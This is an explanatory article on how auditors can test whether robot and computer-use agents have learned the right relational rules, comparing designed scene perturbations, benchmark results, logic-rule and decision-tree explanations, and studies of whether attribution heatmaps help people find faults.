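An auditor deciding whether an agent is safe to use usually wants to know what it will do when familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar arrangement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' map of the maze can be used to answer this kind of question, while an attribution heatmap explains only what the agent did in one scene.

### A warehouse robot that should stop for people

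Imagine a robot that fetches goods from a warehouse shelf. It pauses at a checkpoint in the aisle, looks ahead, and either drives on or stops. It should stop if a person is nearer than the shelf, because that person is in its way. During training, the shelf was always 4 metres from the checkpoint and people were never more than 3 metres away. The robot learned to make the right decision every time, but at least four rules would have produced this perfect record:

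- **Person present** (identity): stop if a person is anywhere in view.
- **Anything close** (positional): stop if any object is within 3 metres.
- **Person close** (identity and position): stop if a person is within 3 metres.
- **Person in front** (relational): stop if a person is nearer than the shelf.

Suppose the person is at 2 metres and the shelf at 4. The robot stops under all four rules, and if we hide the person, it drives on. If we hide the shelf instead, the robot still stops under the first three rules, and it also stops under the relational rule if that rule treats a missing shelf as very far away. Masking and Shapley values then give the person all the credit and the shelf none, whichever rule the robot has learned.

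Three of the four rules lead to wrong decisions in other layouts, but an auditor would probably find this heatmap reassuring because the robot should stop for people and the map highlights a person. The map doesn't highlight the shelf even for the correct rule, which compares the person's distance with the shelf's.

### Testing the robot

The auditor can write down what each rule predicts for a set of changed scenes, then run the robot on them. "Go" means the robot drives on.

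| Scene | Person present | Anything close | Person close | Person in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: person 2 m, shelf 4 m | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Crate replaces person: crate 2 m, shelf 4 m | Go | Stop | Go | Go |
| Person moves: person 5 m, shelf 4 m | Stop | Go | Go | Go |
| Shelf moves nearer: person 2 m, shelf 1 m | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both move 4 m away: person 6 m, shelf 8 m | Stop | Go | Go | Stop |
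| Person and shelf swap: person 4 m, shelf 2 m | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| Control, shelf moves away: person 2 m, shelf 7 m | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Moving both objects away and swapping them are together enough to identify the rule, because each rule predicts a different pair of decisions. The swap alone isn't enough, since a robot with the "person close" rule would also make the right decision. Moving both objects away matters most for safety, because under "anything close" and "person close" the robot would drive towards a person who is in its way. The other rows are useful because the robot may have learned a rule that isn't on the list.

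An unfamiliar scene might also change the robot's decision, whatever its rule. The auditor should therefore include random changes of the same size that shouldn't affect the decision under any of the rules. In the control row, the shelf moves the same 3 metres as when it moves nearer, but in the opposite direction. If the robot drives on in 90% of scenes where the shelf moves nearer and in 5% of the controls, it is probably responding to the arrangement. If the control figure is 60%, the unfamiliarity of the scene could explain much of the effect. The experiments that reversed position codes in vision-language models needed random permutations as controls for the same reason.

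Each test needs many scenes, with different people, lighting and distances. If a robot makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen layouts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate on layouts of that kind is below about 1%. A robot that failed 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all 300 ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

### What the tests cost

The auditor needs a simulator, or inputs that are easy to edit. Moving a person in a simulated warehouse requires changing one number, but moving one in a photograph requires filling in the background and correcting the person's size and shadow. Editing mistakes could also affect the agent's decision.

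The number of combinations also grows quickly. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Placing five objects at ten possible distances each gives 100,000 scenes. Bilodeau and colleagues' estimates for direct tests also grow exponentially, so in practice an auditor has to choose which relations to test.

The hardest relation to detect is one that nobody thinks to test for. The robot might compare the person with the largest object in view, which in training was always the shelf. This rule gives the right answer in every row of the table, but it would fail if someone parked a truck in the aisle. Random layouts with many kinds of objects might expose the fault, but only if one includes a truck in the wrong place.

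### Robot arms in new layouts

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) ran several tests of this kind on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. The tasks come from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting orange juice into a basket. Recent models succeed well over 90% of the time in the usual layouts. In a harder version, LIBERO-PRO, some objects trade places. After such a swap, five of the six earlier models on its public leaderboard succeed at most 6% of the time in any group of tasks. The sixth, π0.5, succeeds between 8% and 38% of the time across the groups.

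Singh and Kanjilal compared π0.5 with their own model, RageVLA, as the object to be picked up moved farther along one side of the table:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

The last row shows why auditors must check that the task is possible in each test scene. When the object was moved 35 cm, it was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other five, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time and π0.5 still never did. RageVLA had trained on randomly rearranged scenes and π0.5 on the original ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from RageVLA's design. RageVLA also did much worse when the object was moved 28 cm in the other direction (49.5%).

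Another experiment shows how masking can miss an important input. Besides camera images, RageVLA receives a list of the objects and their positions. In the original layouts, removing the list had no effect on the success rate, which stayed at 96.5%. But when Singh and Kanjilal gave each object in the list another object's position and left the images unchanged, success fell to 21.5%. A masking score based on success would be zero for the list, even though false positions in it make most attempts fail. Training included runs without the list, so the model can apparently manage when the list is missing, but relies on it when it is present. Success rates alone don't show whether the arm reached for the false positions or failed in some other way.

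Other robot policies have similar trouble. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robots under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and object layouts. On its layout test, the success rate of the policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell 21.3 percentage points to 67.3%. The policy outperformed others mainly in scenes that looked different but kept the same geometry. All these results come from simulations.

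### Computer-use agents

Agents that operate websites face similar changes whenever a page is redesigned. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 390 steps from web tasks. The models had to click the right element of a page, given either its name ("Click on 'Submit' button") or its relation to another element ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Accuracy was 27 to 56 percentage points lower with the relational instructions. UI-TARS-1.5 had the largest drop, from 91% to 35%.

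Shrinking the page to 70% of its size lowered accuracy by another 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised absolute positions, and some clicks did land where the target had been before the change. Shrinking the page also makes everything harder to read. Reducing only the text size had no significant effect, so legibility is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

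The study also shows why auditors should compare the same scene before and after a change. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the buttons and restyled the page, accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point. Yet 698 of 4,680 answers (15%) changed, 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. The buttons' order and appearance changed together, so this test can't show how much of the effect came from position.

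Identifying elements before clicking does not always prevent such problems. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual changes to the screen reduced performance by 6.6% to 12.5% for three agents that predict coordinates directly, and by 20% to 62.5% for three that first identify an element. These agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers help by keeping layouts stable, because agents often struggle when equivalent controls move.

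### Logic rules learned from behaviour

An auditor could look for a readable description of the whole policy instead of testing one relation after another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) did this for two agents that carry requested shelves to a delivery point in a simulated warehouse. Inductive logic programming searches for short rules that reproduce a set of examples, in this case pairs of a situation and the agent's action. One rule was to move forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

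Such rules can express direction and distance, which a heatmap can't. However, at the end of training, the rules predicted the agents' actions less than 30% of the time. They did best on picking up and putting down shelves. In larger warehouses, they generally matched the agents' actions less often, but still did best on those two tasks. The measure counts how often a rule fires when the agent takes the corresponding action. It doesn't directly penalise a rule that also fires when the agent does something else, though the search for rules discourages this.

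Veronese and colleagues also altered the facts in the rules, such as which shelf the agent was carrying, to see which ones mattered. Changing the other agent's position made little difference, so they suggest that the rules could omit it. A safety auditor shouldn't infer from this that the agents ignore each other, because the test altered the rules rather than the agents' surroundings, and the rules don't account for most of what the agents do.

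### Decision trees and DistShift

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether there is lava on the square ahead. A tree that imitates a neural network, as in SCoBots, may behave differently from the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that avoids this problem by training the tree itself as the agent's policy.

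Marton and colleagues tried it on DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must walk around lava to reach a goal. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left. It ignored the goal's location. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree suggested it would. After they retrained it with both in random places, the new tree checked for the goal and the agent solved the rearranged levels.

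An accurate heatmap might have revealed part of this fault, because if the policy never checks for the goal, the heatmap should give the goal a score of zero. The tree also showed what the agent was doing instead. But DistShift is a very simple world designed to expose such mistakes, and a tree with hundreds of tests would be much harder to read.

SYMPOL's tree is an exact description of the agent because it is the agent. The price can be worse performance. The table shows average rewards on two control tasks, where higher is better:

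| Policy | Pendulum | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −191 | 241 |
| SYMPOL tree | −323 | −57 |
| Imitation tree, up to 8 levels | −854 | −150 |
| Imitation tree, up to 5 levels | −1,251 | −197 |

The imitation trees failed to copy the network on these tasks. On DistShift they matched the network's score of 0.95 in the training layout, but they may still behave differently from it in new layouts.

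Neither approach can directly express the warehouse robot's rule. Each test in a SYMPOL tree compares one feature with a fixed number, and so do the numerical conditions in Veronese and colleagues' rules. To describe "the person is nearer than the shelf" with distances from 0 to 3, they would need three rules:

- The person is at 0 and the shelf is at 1 or more.
- The person is at 1 or less and the shelf is at 2 or more.
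- The person is at 2 or less and the shelf is at 3.

A reader could probably recognise the relation here, but with distances from 0 to 100 there would be 100 such rules. Adding the difference between the two distances as a feature would reduce them to one rule. But someone would first have to think of adding it, as with concept bottlenecks.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works on policies that people can read directly and 34 on readable imitations of opaque policies. Counterfactual methods, which look for a change in the situation that would change the agent's action, are less common but closer to what an auditor needs.

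### Do heatmaps help people find faults?

One argument against using attribution in audits is that it adds little to looking at test cases. It explains only inputs the auditor already has and reveals little about very different ones. The auditor could instead watch the agent handle many inputs and note which features go with which behaviour. To be worth using, attribution should help the auditor find faults that this simpler method misses, or find them faster.

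In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled test of whether explanations help reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and confirmed that adding the shortcut to an image usually changed the prediction. They also trained comparison models that didn't rely on the shortcut.

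On images with the tag, the faulty models' heatmaps usually highlighted it, but the sound models' heatmaps often did too. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the sound model's map scored 0.76 and the faulty model's scored 0.71, so the sound model's map was a false alarm. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the fault was hard to detect with these methods.

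Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the tag gave no warning of the fault. The faulty and sound models' maps did look fairly different for three of the four methods (similarities of 0.32 to 0.42), but an auditor with only one model can't compare them.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw other explanations and some saw only the predictions. The table gives the median recommendations, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), of people who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts:

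| What participants saw | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Predictions and heatmaps | 4 | 3 |

The heatmaps made people less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Among people told about possible shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty model (median 2). TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) likewise found that heatmaps could reflect a planted background shortcut while users remained unsure whether to recommend the model.

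Participants couldn't choose new images to test, so the study doesn't show whether heatmaps are better or worse than active testing. The shortcuts were also things a heatmap could in principle highlight, such as a tag. People would probably find it harder to notice a faulty relation between a person and a shelf, both of which belong in the scene.

Attribution is useful because it takes little compute and can suggest what to test. A gradient map takes a single backward pass through the network, while the robot tests may take thousands of runs. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a model with a planted shortcut where one method marked the blue-sky background as the important feature, which is a useful clue for debugging. Lu and Datta's order scores led them to a new test that exposed a large difference between two repaired language models. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in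 *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also consider feature scores useful for understanding how agents process images, but often limited to low-level features.

A heatmap could save an auditor time: narrowing 20 objects down to five would leave 10 pairs to test instead of 190. But the shelf had a score of zero on the warehouse robot's heatmap, so an auditor who tested only the highlighted objects would never move it. The shortlist should also include every object in the intended rule and some chosen at random.
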